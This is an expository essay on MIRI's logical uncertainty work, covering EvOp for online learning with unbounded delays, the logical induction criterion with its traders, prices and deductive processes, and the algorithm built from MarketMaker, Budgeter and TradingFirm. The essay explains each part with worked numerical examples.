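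### Feedback that arrives too late

The weights of sleeping experts change only when outcomes arrive, and the outcome of a huge computation may arrive more than a million forecasts later. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies this problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of predictions and gets feedback as it goes. The program receives the results of small computations, learns to predict medium-sized ones, and eventually has to predict computations far larger than any it has seen. The delay before feedback has no upper limit.

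"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" assumes that outcomes are produced by chance, so that every prediction has a correct probability, and asks whether a program can find that probability from the predictions of a collection of forecasters. It doesn't try to say what the correct probability for a digit of pi would be.

The central example is a series of fair coins. The forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and they learn how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The loss for giving heads probability p is (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. The best forecaster always predicts 1/2 and loses 1/4 each time. A rival gambler always predicts 1 and loses either 0 or 1 each time.

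Suppose the first three coins all land tails. After 111 predictions, the sensible forecaster has lost 27.75 points and the gambler 111. If the fourth coin lands heads, the sensible forecaster loses another 250 points over the next thousand predictions and the gambler loses none, which puts the gambler ahead, with total losses of 111 against 277.75. If the fifth lands tails, the gambler loses ten thousand points over the next ten thousand predictions and falls behind again. The lead keeps changing forever because the newest coin always accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far. Anyone who judges forecasters by their total losses will therefore keep following whichever did better on the latest coin.

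The usual standard in this field is regret, the difference between a program's total loss and that of the best forecaster in the collection. A program is consistent if its expected regret per prediction goes to zero. No program can be consistent if the collection contains two gamblers, one who bets on heads and one who bets on tails. At the end of each coin, the gambler who was right about it has lost at most a tenth of the possible points, while the sensible forecaster has lost a quarter, so the sensible forecaster's regret is at least 15% of the possible total. Another program could do better only by guessing the coins correctly, and since they are fair, it will be wrong infinitely often.

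Giving later predictions less weight, so that each coin counts equally, would fix this example, but not one where the kth coin is predicted 10 to the power of 10ᵏ times. One could choose new weights for that case too, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that this amounts to building in the right answer, much as a programmer could hard-code 0.30103.

An algorithm called EvOp compares forecasters differently. The gamblers profit from placing many bets on one coin before seeing it. So when two forecasters disagree, EvOp scores one prediction from each and ignores their other predictions until it observes the outcome. It then looks for another disagreement to score, so each coin counts only once. After a hundred coins, the sensible forecaster has lost 25 points and the gambler about 50, and a single lucky toss can't close the gap.

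EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival and copies the forecaster whose worst score is lowest. Two adjustments make this workable when there are infinitely many forecasters. Those further down the list start with a handicap, so only finitely many are in contention at any time. The forecaster being examined also gets a small bonus with every comparison, so the longer a rival takes to outperform it, the larger the margin the rival needs.

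The theorem is that if some forecaster in the collection makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, and the outcomes it predicts all arrive eventually, then EvOp's losses on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's losses. The forecaster may abstain outside that subsequence, so EvOp can follow different specialists on different subjects, which a reasoner facing many irreducible patterns would need to do.

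The guarantee is weaker than consistency in some respects. It does not cover a forecaster that is very good but not optimal, even if that forecaster is the best one available. It also barely constrains speed. In the coin example, EvOp gets one comparison per coin, and twenty comparisons take more than ten billion billion predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general bound on the waiting time and remark that calling it weak "is an understatement". If the outcomes come from running arbitrary programs, some of which never halt, the bound is infinite.

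Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker considering MIRI for funding, sent an early version of the paper to outside experts. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains two reviews of that version, both largely unfavourable. One reviewer called the impossibility result trivial, though new. If feedback on the nth prediction takes exponentially long in n, a program has received almost no feedback at any given time and can't determine whom to follow. The reviewer also found errors in the proofs, which seemed repairable with considerable effort, and pointed out that earlier work already covered unbounded delays that grow slowly enough. A version of the paper repairs one of the errors by bounding the probability separately for each fixed number of comparisons, as the reviewer had suggested.

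The other reviewer doubted the argument about the coins, objecting that the sensible forecaster expects to lose no more than either gambler, so its expected regret should vanish. This is right if one picks a rival first and then averages over the coin tosses. But the paper defines regret by picking the best rival after the coins have landed, and the argument holds under that definition. The objection does show that the sensible forecaster would not have failed under a less strict definition.

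For logical uncertainty, the larger problem is that the theorem applies to random sequences, and the digits of pi are not random. Extending it to them would require a definition of sequences that merely look random to forecasters with limited time. Irreducible patterns were a first attempt at one. Garrabrant and colleagues say they know of no satisfactory general definition, although they expect EvOp to work on any sequence that met one. They also see no reason why EvOp's probabilities should be logically consistent. It might give "this program halts and outputs 1" and its negation probabilities that add up to much more or much less than 1.

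MIRI reported in April 2016 that the methods behind EvOp did not appear to help with inductive coherence, or vice versa. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with a reviewer who was not much impressed by inductive coherence, and added that he found neither paper particularly compelling on its own. But he had been surprised that the simple brute-force methods for the two goals did not combine.

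## One betting criterion for both goals

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant realized that one condition on bets would cover both of the goals he had spent about ten months trying to combine: passing the Benford test and having beliefs with a coherent limit. The condition involves a gambler who starts with a finite amount of money, sees the reasoner's probabilities every day, and bets against them whenever he likes. The reasoner must not let any such gambler win without bound. One type of gambler can do so if she fails the Benford test, and another can if her beliefs have no coherent limit, so a reasoner who meets the condition achieves both goals.

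The idea is close to the sleeping experts in Garrabrant's November 2015 algorithm, because a gambler can specialize in one kind of claim and otherwise stay out of the market. Taylor suggested using only gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the probabilities. That same day, she and Garrabrant showed that a reasoner can avoid being exploited by such gamblers, and that these gamblers are still enough to enforce both goals. The group spent the next six months tidying the theory. For much of that time it was undecided about publishing, which may be why MIRI still presented the two goals as not yet combined in its April 2016 announcement.

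### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

The published definition uses Ramsey and de Finetti's shares, which are worth $1 if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price that day of a share in φ.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. She has to write her beliefs down because what she believes now may differ from what she could work out. Most people know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with fourteen ones they have to count. If a program can compute all the columns, their sequence is called a market.

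A deductive process, which is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any, supplies the theorems. In the standard example, the output on day n is every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

The definition also uses worlds to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence released so far true. Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. Before the process has released anything about the 87,653rd digit of pi, the digit is a 3 in some plausible worlds and a 7 in others. In some it is both, because the rules for "and", "or" and "not" don't limit a digit to one value. Each new theorem removes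 some worlds. If the process eventually releases every theorem, the worlds that are never removed are exactly those consistent with the theory.

### What a trader does

A trader is a strategy that uses the prices up to the current day to produce buy and sell orders. If it buys three shares of φ at 40 cents each and sells two shares of ψ at 30 cents each, it pays 60 cents overall. It may sell shares it doesn't own, in which case it owes $1 per share if the sentence is true.

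In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It pays $2.47 in total. If the deductive process has not yet released anything relevant, the trader's net worth depends on which plausible world one uses to value its shares:

| "1+1=2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Net worth |
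|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $4 − $1 = $3 | $0.53 |
| True | False | $4 | $1.53 |
| False | True | −$3 − $1 = −$4 | −$6.47 |
| False | False | −$3 | −$5.47 |

Releasing "1+1=2" rules out the last two rows. The trader is then at least 53 cents ahead, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

The definition places two limits on traders. Their orders must vary continuously with the prices, which is needed to make the prices computable. A trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price passes 50 cents, but it can buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents and then gradually begin to sell. The definition also considers only efficient traders, those for which a program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The number of steps allowed therefore grows each day, but at a limited rate.

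### Bounded below, unbounded above

Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the net worth, in world W, of everything a trader has bought and sold up to day n. The trader exploits the prices if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, and W is any world plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion says that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

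Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process releases the theorem on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent $9.50, and its shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so its lowest net worth is −$9.50. From day 20 onward, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by $10 on day 20 and by $500 on day 1,000. Its net worth never falls below −$9.50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the prices.

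A trader can also exploit the prices without ever holding a share that pays out. In the earlier example of the theorem "A or B", the reasoner prices the two unprovable parts at 20 and 30 cents, so ten shares of each cost $5 together. Before the process releases the theorem, both parts are false in some plausible world, and there the trader has lost its $5. Afterward, the shares are worth $10 if one part is true and $20 if both are, so the trader is ahead by $5 or $15. If the reasoner keeps offering these prices, the trader can gain at least $5 each time by repeating the purchase every day, although nobody ever finds out which part is true.

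Demski had worried that a bet on a sentence nobody ever settles might never pay off. The definition deals with this by counting a gain as soon as every plausible world agrees on it. Someone who cares only about money they can collect could still object to this rule, but without it the criterion would barely constrain the probabilities of independent sentences.

The lower bound represents the gambler's finite starting wealth. Suppose φ is independent and the reasoner prices it at 50 cents. After a thousand days, a trader who buys a share every day is ahead by $500 in the plausible worlds where φ is true and behind by $500 in those where it is false. If unlimited gains were enough for exploitation, this trader would exploit a sensible price, and any reasoner unsure about an independent sentence would be exploitable. The definition doesn't fix the size of the bound, so a trader may fall a million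 dollars behind and still exploit the prices later.

Only unlimited gains count, because a reasoner must lose some money while learning. Suppose she raises the price of "1+1=2" from 50 cents to $1 on day 20. A trader who has bought one share every day makes $9.50 on the first nineteen shares and nothing on later ones. She can't prevent this kind of loss, because for any theorem she hasn't reached yet, some trader has it written into its program from the start.

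A drawback of this tolerance is that the criterion, like inductive coherence, permits 10¹⁰⁰ days of useless answers, because the reasoner loses only a finite amount to any one trader in that time.

### Why each price settles

Suppose the price of φ falls below 40 cents infinitely often and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader buys one share when the price is below 40 cents, waits until it is above 60, sells, and starts again. It makes at least 20 cents per round, or $100 after 500 rounds. It never owns more than one share, so it is never more than 40 cents behind. This holds whether or not φ is true, and even if no one ever settles it.

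Any sequence of prices that fails to converge crosses some gap like this infinitely often, though the gap may be much narrower than 20 cents. The criterion therefore forces the price of every sentence to converge. This all-or-nothing trader breaks the continuity rule, so the full proof uses one that buys gradually as the price falls and sells gradually as it rises.

For some undecidable sentences, Demski's troll can make a Bayesian's belief swing forever between near 0 and near 1. A trader who buys near 0 and sells near 1 would make almost a dollar each time, so this Bayesian does not meet the criterion.

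### Why the limits are coherent

Since every price has a limit, we can ask whether the limits obey Gaifman's three conditions. The conditions on theorems and refutable sentences follow easily. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the deductive process to establish the theorem and then buy a share every day, making about 10 cents on each with no further risk. If the price of a refutable sentence settled at 10 cents, the trader would sell a share every day instead.

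For the condition on exclusive sentences, suppose it is a theorem that A and B are not both true. Suppose also that the price of A settles at 30 cents, B at 20 cents, and "A or B" at 60 cents, when coherence requires 50. A trader waits until the theorem has been proved and all three prices are within a cent of their limits. Each day from then on, it sells one share of "A or B" for at least 59 cents and buys one share each of A and B for at most 52 cents in total.

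These shares cancel out in every plausible world. If A is true, the trader's share of A is worth $1 and it owes $1 on "A or B", and the same goes for B. If neither is true, all the shares are worthless. The trader therefore keeps at least 7 cents a day forever. If the price of "A or B" were too low, the trader would buy that share and sell the other two.

The trader's strategy depends on the day by which the prices have come within a cent of their limits. There may be no way to work out this day from the prices seen so far, but some trader has it written into its program. The criterion forbids exploitation by every efficient trader, including those that nobody could identify.

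The crude reasoner fails the criterion because she prices both φ and not-φ at 0 forever if φ is independent. A trader can buy one share of each every day for nothing, and each pair is worth $1 in every plausible world.

### Why the frequencies come out right

The remaining goal concerns lists of claims that look random. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the irreducible patterns of the earlier work with a simpler definition. A weighting gives each sentence on a list a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out an infinite part of the list. A list of sentences that the theory can each prove or refute is pseudorandom with frequency p if

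(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) converges to p as n grows,

where wᵢ is the weight of the ith sentence and tᵢ is 1 if that sentence is a theorem and 0 otherwise. This must hold for every weighting that an efficient program can define in terms of the price history, with weights that vary continuously with the prices.

Unlike the definition of an irreducible pattern, this one doesn't specify how quickly the proportion must approach p. It also allows the selection to depend on the reasoner's own prices, for example by selecting the claims she prices above 50 cents. If independent tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences were true, the list would almost surely be pseudorandom.

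The theorem is that if an efficient program can write out a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that is pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p. The reasoner isn't told which sentences form such a list, or what p is.

To see why, let φₙ be the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows enormously fast with n. Assume the list is pseudorandom with frequency 10%. Suppose the reasoner prices φₙ at 6 cents or less on infinitely many days n. A trader might buy a share on each of those days, since the shares are worth 10 cents on average. But it could buy shares much faster than the deductive process settles the claims. In some plausible worlds all the unsettled claims are false, so the trader's possible losses might have no bound.

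A more careful trader buys one share, then waits until the deductive process has settled that claim before buying another. It checks by running the process for as long as its time limit allows, so it may detect a result late but always detects it eventually. Its decision to buy on a given day depends only on the prices and on calculations it has time to do. Its purchases therefore form one of the weightings in the definition (once the trader is smoothed to obey the continuity rule), and the proportion of true claims among them converges to 10%.

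After a thousand purchases, the trader has paid at most $60, and if about a hundred of the claims were true, its shares are worth about $100. The trader may lose money at first, but from some purchase onward, the proportion of true claims stays above 8%, which puts it ahead by at least 2 cents for every share it has bought. Its gains therefore grow without limit, while its losses stay bounded. If the reasoner's prices were too high on infinitely many days, a similar trader would profit by selling. Since the criterion rules out both traders, the prices must converge to 10 cents.

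The lower bound on net worth also rules out the gambler who always predicts heads, whom EvOp needed a special rule to handle. Suppose heads costs 50 cents and he buys one share per prediction, which means a thousand shares on the fourth coin. He could lose $500 on that coin, $5,000 on the fifth, and ten times the previous amount on each coin after that. Because his possible losses are unbounded, he doesn't exploit the price of 50 cents, even though he is often far ahead.

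The patient trader makes only one purchase for each claim that the process settles. If results take exponentially long to arrive, the reasoner can misprice the claims for a very long time before she loses much. The theorem guarantees that her prices converge but gives no bound on how long this takes.

If the claims that 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1 are pseudorandom with frequency log₁₀(2), the theorem implies that a logical inductor's prices for them converge to about 30.1 cents, as the Benford test requires. Nobody has proved this assumption or the one in the original test. The two assumptions differ somewhat, because here the first digits must look random even to someone who can see the reasoner's prices, and the reasoner may take far longer to compute those prices than any trader takes to compute its orders.

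### How the criterion differs from the Dutch book condition

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the criterion as a weaker version of the classical demand that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against a rational person. It weakens that demand by changing the opponent's computing power, the size of the loss that counts, and how the bets are valued.

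The classical condition covers every set of bets, however hard it is to find, while the criterion covers only strategies that a polynomial-time program can produce. Garrabrant and colleagues credit part of the inspiration to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that questions about logical uncertainty can't be answered without the theory of computational difficulty. Some limit on the traders is necessary, though the exact one isn't crucial. Consider, for each n, the sentence "On day n, the reasoner's price for this sentence is below 50 cents." A trader with unlimited time could run the reasoner's program to learn the price in advance. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells one. Either way it makes at least 50 cents. By waiting for each result before trading again, it would exploit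 any prices that a program can compute. A reasoner can therefore hope to resist only traders that don't have time to run her program.

The classical condition also treats any guaranteed loss as irrational, even one cent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares the prices of φ and not-not-φ, then buys the cheaper one and sells the other in a quantity equal to the price difference. If the prices are 45 and 55 cents, it trades a tenth of a share of each and makes one cent. If the gap is 10 cents on the first day and halves every day, the trader makes about 1.3 cents in total. The prices allow a Dutch book every day, but this trader does not exploit them, as it would if the gap were 10 cents on infinitely many days.

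The last difference is in how one values the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives several versions of the axiom about certainty. The weakest requires probability 1 only for the truths of propositional logic, which depend only on words like "and", "or" and "not". Stricter versions require it for all logical truths, or even for all necessary truths. The criterion in effect starts with the weakest standard and tightens it as the deductive process outputs theorems.

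This helps the reasoner who prices each possible value of the 87,653rd digit of pi at 10 cents. On the classical view, a bookie who has secretly computed that the digit is 7 and spent $10 on that claim has already won. Under the criterion, until the process settles the digit, it is 3 in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds he loses his $10. The reasoner can therefore defend her prices as someone would defend offering even odds on a coin that the bookie has peeked at.

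In one respect the criterion is stricter than the classical condition. A Dutch book must make money in every case, but a trader can exploit the prices even if it makes money in only some plausible worlds, as long as its gains there are unbounded and its losses in the others are bounded. Suppose the price of an independent sentence is 50 cents on the first day and halves every day. A trader who buys one share a day spends no more than a dollar in total. In the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, the value of its shares grows without bound. In the others it loses the money it spent, so its bets exploit the prices without being a Dutch book.

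### What Hacking and Eells had asked for

Philosophers had been asking for a weaker condition for decades. The criterion's rule for valuing bets resembles Hacking's 1967 proposal, since a relation between sentences affects the value of a trader's shares only after the deductive process has made that relation available. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as close to Hacking's in spirit, but they ultimately consider his methods unsatisfactory.

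Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, approached the question from the philosophy of science. He called it very unrealistic to suppose that a scientist's degrees of belief reflect every logical fact that the usual axioms cover, and he wanted weaker versions of those axioms. They would help explain how the anomaly in Mercury's orbit could support general relativity even though astronomers already knew about the anomaly. On the account he discusses, the new evidence was the discovery that the theory explains the anomaly, and a scientist can make such a discovery only if she doesn't already know all the logical relations.

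One attempt to write down weaker axioms was by the philosopher Daniel Garber in 1983. Garber treated "A implies B" as a new basic sentence that can have any probability, and added one rule:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B")

Under this rule, anyone who is certain of A and certain that A implies B must also be certain of B. But the rule would also hold if "implies" meant "and", and it barely constrains the probability that A implies B. Eells thought the general strategy was sound but that Garber had not developed it adequately.

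Allowing a reasoner to be unsure about logic doesn't specify how unsure she should be. Hacking's rule, which requires her to respect a logical relation only once she has established it, doesn't specify this either. The rule also applies only to her beliefs about particular sentences at a particular time, when a good guess and a bad one may be equally consistent with everything she has worked out.

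The logical induction criterion rules out more than Hacking's rule does because it judges her prices over an endless series of claims. Suppose she gives 99% to the claim that a digit of pi is a 3 until she has computed it, and does this for ever more remote digits. Hacking's rule permits this. But if a tenth of these claims are true and the list is pseudorandom, a trader can sell her a share at 99 cents, wait for the result, and sell her another, making about 89 cents per share on average for as long as she keeps setting that price. For any single digit, though, the criterion permits 99% just as Hacking's rule does.

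## How the prices are computed

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion, whatever deductive process supplies the theorems. The main obstacle is circularity, because the traders' orders depend on the day's prices, and the reasoner has to choose those prices so that the orders don't cost her too much.

### A sentence about its own price

A trader with unlimited time could profit from the earlier sentence, "On day n, the reasoner's price for this sentence is below 50 cents," by running the reasoner's program before trading. A trader with limited time could profit without running the program if its orders could switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changed. It could buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one share at any other price, making at least 50 cents whatever price the reasoner set. Limiting the traders' computing time is therefore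 not enough to protect the reasoner.

The continuity rule solves this problem. Suppose the trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and changes its order evenly in between, so that it buys 0.7 shares at 49.3 cents. There must then be a price at which it orders nothing, here 50 cents, and the reasoner can choose that price. The switch from buying to selling can be arbitrarily steep, say between 49.999 and 50.001 cents, as long as it isn't a jump. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule as a limit on precision, since a small enough change in the prices barely changes a trader's orders.

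Taylor proposed the rule by analogy with reflective oracles, which *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) had introduced the year before. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is this program's probability of returning 1 above p?", even for programs that consult the oracle themselves. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program that queries the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite can therefore get each answer half the time, without contradiction. In both settings, the paradox depends on a jump between two extremes and disappears once values in between are possible.

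The resulting theorem about self-referential sentences covers any threshold. Let p be a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and let χₙ be the sentence "On day n, the reasoner's price for this sentence is below p." If the reasoner is a logical inductor, then

Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p as n grows.

To see why, suppose p is 80% and the price is below 79 cents on infinitely many of these days. A trader can buy a full share when the price is 79 cents or less, reduce its order gradually to zero as the price rises to 79.5 cents, and wait for each result before buying again. In the long run, about 80% of its full shares pay a dollar, so it makes an average profit of about 1 cent or more on each. A similar trader would profit by selling if the price kept rising above 81 cents. The criterion rules out both traders, and the same argument works for any margin around 80 cents.

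The theorem doesn't determine which side of 80 cents each price falls on. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the prices come so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will be, and the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%. They compare the reasoner to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely she is to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If she becomes very confident of the claim, it will be false, and if she comes to doubt it, it will be true, so her belief hovers around 80%.

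The rule makes a real concession, since it excludes exactly those traders who could prove the reasoner wrong. Anyone who reads every digit of Pₙ(χₙ) knows whether χₙ is true, while the reasoner gives it about 80% on that day. Some concession is unavoidable, because no price would satisfy a trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at the threshold. The mistake is also temporary. From the next day on, the reasoner can look up what her price was, and her price for that sentence eventually goes to 0 or 1.

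### Setting prices against one trader

The algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker sets prices at which one given trader gains almost nothing. Budgeter caps a trader's losses. TradingFirm merges all efficient traders into one, so that MarketMaker only has to set prices against that trader.

MarketMaker receives the trader's order for the day before it sets the prices. The order is a formula instead of a fixed quantity, so MarketMaker can calculate what the trader would buy or sell at any prices. The formula may combine current prices, past prices and fixed fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, or dividing by a number that is at least 1. For example, an order for "0.8 minus the price of φ" shares buys 0.3 shares at 50 cents and sells 0.1 shares at 90 cents.

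When there is only one sentence to price, MarketMaker can choose any price at which the trader orders nothing. If no such price exists, then by continuity the trader either buys at every price or sells at every price. MarketMaker sets the price at $1, the most a share can be worth, if the trader always buys, and at $0 if the trader always sells.

With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem here. Picture the possible prices of k sentences as the points of a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The theorem states that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Let V(φ) be the price of φ, and let T(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at the prices V. The map replaces each price by

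max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

The map adds the trader's order for each sentence to that sentence's price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to dollars is odd, but it has the right effect. At a fixed point, the map changes no price. If the trader is buying φ there, its price must already be $1, since otherwise the addition would raise it. Likewise, if the trader is selling φ, its price must already be $0. The trader therefore can't gain in any world at these prices.

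Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist but doesn't give a way to find them. Suppose a trader orders (b − 0.5) shares of A and (0.5 − a) shares of B, where a and b are the prices of A and B. It orders nothing when both prices are 50 cents. But if we start with A at 60 cents and B at 50 and apply the map repeatedly, the prices move to 60 and 40, then 50 and 30, then 30 and 30, then 10 and 50. They spiral outwards until they reach the limits of $0 and $1, and then circle there forever.

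MarketMaker therefore searches by brute force. On day n, it goes through the possible lists of rational prices for the sentences the trader deals in, and stops at the first list where the day's order would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Checking each list takes finitely many steps because the gain depends only on which of those sentences are true.

The allowance of 2⁻ⁿ is there because the exact fixed point may be irrational. For example, a trader who orders (0.5 − p²) shares at price p stops trading at the square root of one half, which is irrational (about 0.7071). At 70.7 cents, the trader still buys about 0.00015 shares and can gain less than a hundredth of a cent on them. The allowance on day 10 is about a tenth of a cent, so this price passes. In general, the largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices, so some rational prices are always close enough to the fixed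 point to pass.

The allowances over all days add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds $1. A trader who faces MarketMaker alone therefore gains less than a dollar in total and does not exploit the prices.

MarketMaker never uses the deductive process. Its guarantee covers all worlds, including those in which 1+1=2 is false, so it does not depend on any theorems. Theorems affect the prices only through the traders' calculations and the limits on the traders' losses.

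### Capping each trader's losses

Adding up many traders' orders and handing the total to MarketMaker can fail, because one trader's losses can cancel out another's gains. Suppose a skilled trader makes $1 a day and a reckless one loses $1 a day. Their combined order gains nothing, which meets MarketMaker's requirement, but the skilled trader still exploits the prices. Giving the reckless trader a smaller weight doesn't help, because it may double its bets every day.

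Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. Each day it multiplies the trader's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, L / (b + N)),

where N is the trader's net worth so far in that world and L is what today's order would lose there. The sum b + N is the money that the trader still has, so the order goes through unchanged if the trader can afford it in every plausible world. Suppose the budget is $10, the trader is $7 down in some plausible world, and today's order would lose another $6 there. Only $3 is left, so Budgeter halves the order. L depends on today's prices and so does the scaling factor, but the formula uses only operations that orders may contain, so the scaled order is still continuous.

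Budgeter also permanently stops the trader from trading once its original orders would have left it at least b dollars down in a world that was plausible at the time. The trader in the example would have been $13 down, so the halved order is its last on this budget, even if the deductive process later rules out the world with that loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three facts about Budgeter:

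- it leaves a trader's orders alone as long as the trader never falls b dollars behind in a plausible world;
- the scaled trader never falls more than b dollars behind in a plausible world;
- if a trader exploits the prices, so does its scaled version for some b.

The last fact follows from the first. A trader that exploits the prices has bounded losses, so its losses always stay below some whole number of dollars. With that number as the budget, Budgeter never changes the trader's trades.

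### One firm for all efficient traders

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can determine whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore uses the standard trick of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial. For each pair, it runs the program on day n for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program doesn't produce a valid order in time, TradingFirm treats the order as empty. Each pair then defines an efficient trader, and the list includes all of them.

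Trader number k starts on day k, so TradingFirm has only n traders on day n. The budget a trader needs can't be known in advance, so the firm gives each trader a separate account for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The firm's order is the weighted sum of the orders from all these accounts, where trader k's account with a budget of $b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. For example, the first trader's $1 account has weight 1/4, its $2 account has weight 1/8, and the second trader's $1 account also has weight 1/8.

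The sum is computable even though it covers infinitely many accounts. On any given day, a program can find a dollar amount larger than any current trader could have lost so far. Every account with a budget above that amount places its trader's original order, so the program can add the weights of these accounts in one step.

The weights also limit what the firm can lose. If every account lost its whole budget, the firm would lose

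1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 dollars,

because the weights for the different traders add up to 1. Now suppose trader 10 exploits the prices and never falls $5 behind. (It misses the first nine days, but that changes its net worth only by a fixed amount.) The firm's share in its $5 account is 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768, and all the other accounts together cost the firm at most $2. When that account is a million dollars ahead, the firm is therefore at least $28 ahead. The account's gains have no upper limit, so neither do the firm's, and the firm exploits the prices too.

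The complete algorithm repeats two steps each day. TradingFirm combines the traders' orders, using the prices of earlier days, and MarketMaker sets today's prices against the combined order. The proof that this gives a logical inductor now takes a few lines:

1. By the result about MarketMaker, the firm gains less than $1 in total, so it doesn't exploit the prices.
2. By the results about Budgeter and TradingFirm, if any efficient trader exploited the prices, the firm would as well.
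3. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the prices.

The argument also gives a limit on how much each trader can gain. For example, if we divide the gain on trader 10's $5 account by 32,768 and then subtract $2, the result is at most the firm's gain, which stays below $1. The account's gain can therefore never exceed 3 × 32,768, or $98,304. The limits are higher for later traders on the list and for traders with larger budgets, but they are all finite. TradingFirm itself is not an efficient trader, but this is not a problem because MarketMaker has no time limit for examining the firm's order.

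### A market with two traders

Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence φ, with price p. The first trader has weight 1/2 and orders 0.8 − p shares, as if it thought φ was worth 80 cents. The second has weight 1/4 and orders 0.2 − p shares. As long as no budget binds, the firm's order is

(0.8 − p)/2 + (0.2 − p)/4 = 0.45 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 0.6. At 60 cents the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.4. After weighting, each of them trades 0.1 shares, and the orders cancel. The price is an average of the two opinions in which the first counts twice as much. Because of the allowance, MarketMaker would accept slightly different prices, on day 10 anything from about 59.7 to 60.2 cents, but suppose it always finds the exact one.

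Now give each trader a single account with a budget of $1, and let the deductive process refute φ on day 5.

| Day | First trader, after weighting | Second trader, after weighting | Price of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | buys 0.1 | sells 0.1 | 60 cents |
| 5 to 8 | buys 0.1 | sells 0.1 | 60 cents |
| 9 | buys 0.05 | sells 0.05 | 40 cents |
| 10 onward | nothing | nothing | 20 cents |

The refutation doesn't affect the price immediately, because neither trader's formula depends on it. But φ is now false in every plausible world, so the first trader is paying 12 cents a day for worthless shares. After eight days it has lost 96 cents. On day 9 the price drops to 40 cents, and the first trader can afford only a quarter of its usual order at that price. From day 10 its account is closed. Only the second trader is left, and it orders nothing at a price of 20 cents.

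In the full algorithm, the price of a refuted sentence goes to 0, as it should, because the list also contains traders who sell refuted sentences at any price above 0. The toy market shows how this happens without a rule programmed into MarketMaker. Traders who ignore the theorems run out of money, and those who use them remain.

### Borrowed parts and new parts

Much of this method already existed. In *Defensive Forecasting* (2018, first version 2005), Vovk, Takemura and Shafer study a forecaster who predicts a series of yes-or-no events while a gambler bets at her odds. In each round, the gambler has to announce a continuous betting rule before the forecaster names a probability. The authors prove that the forecaster can always keep the gambler's capital from growing. She chooses a probability at which the gambler bets nothing, or 1 or 0 if there is none, just as MarketMaker does for a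 single sentence. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to forecasts with many components, again by finding a point where the gambler bets nothing.

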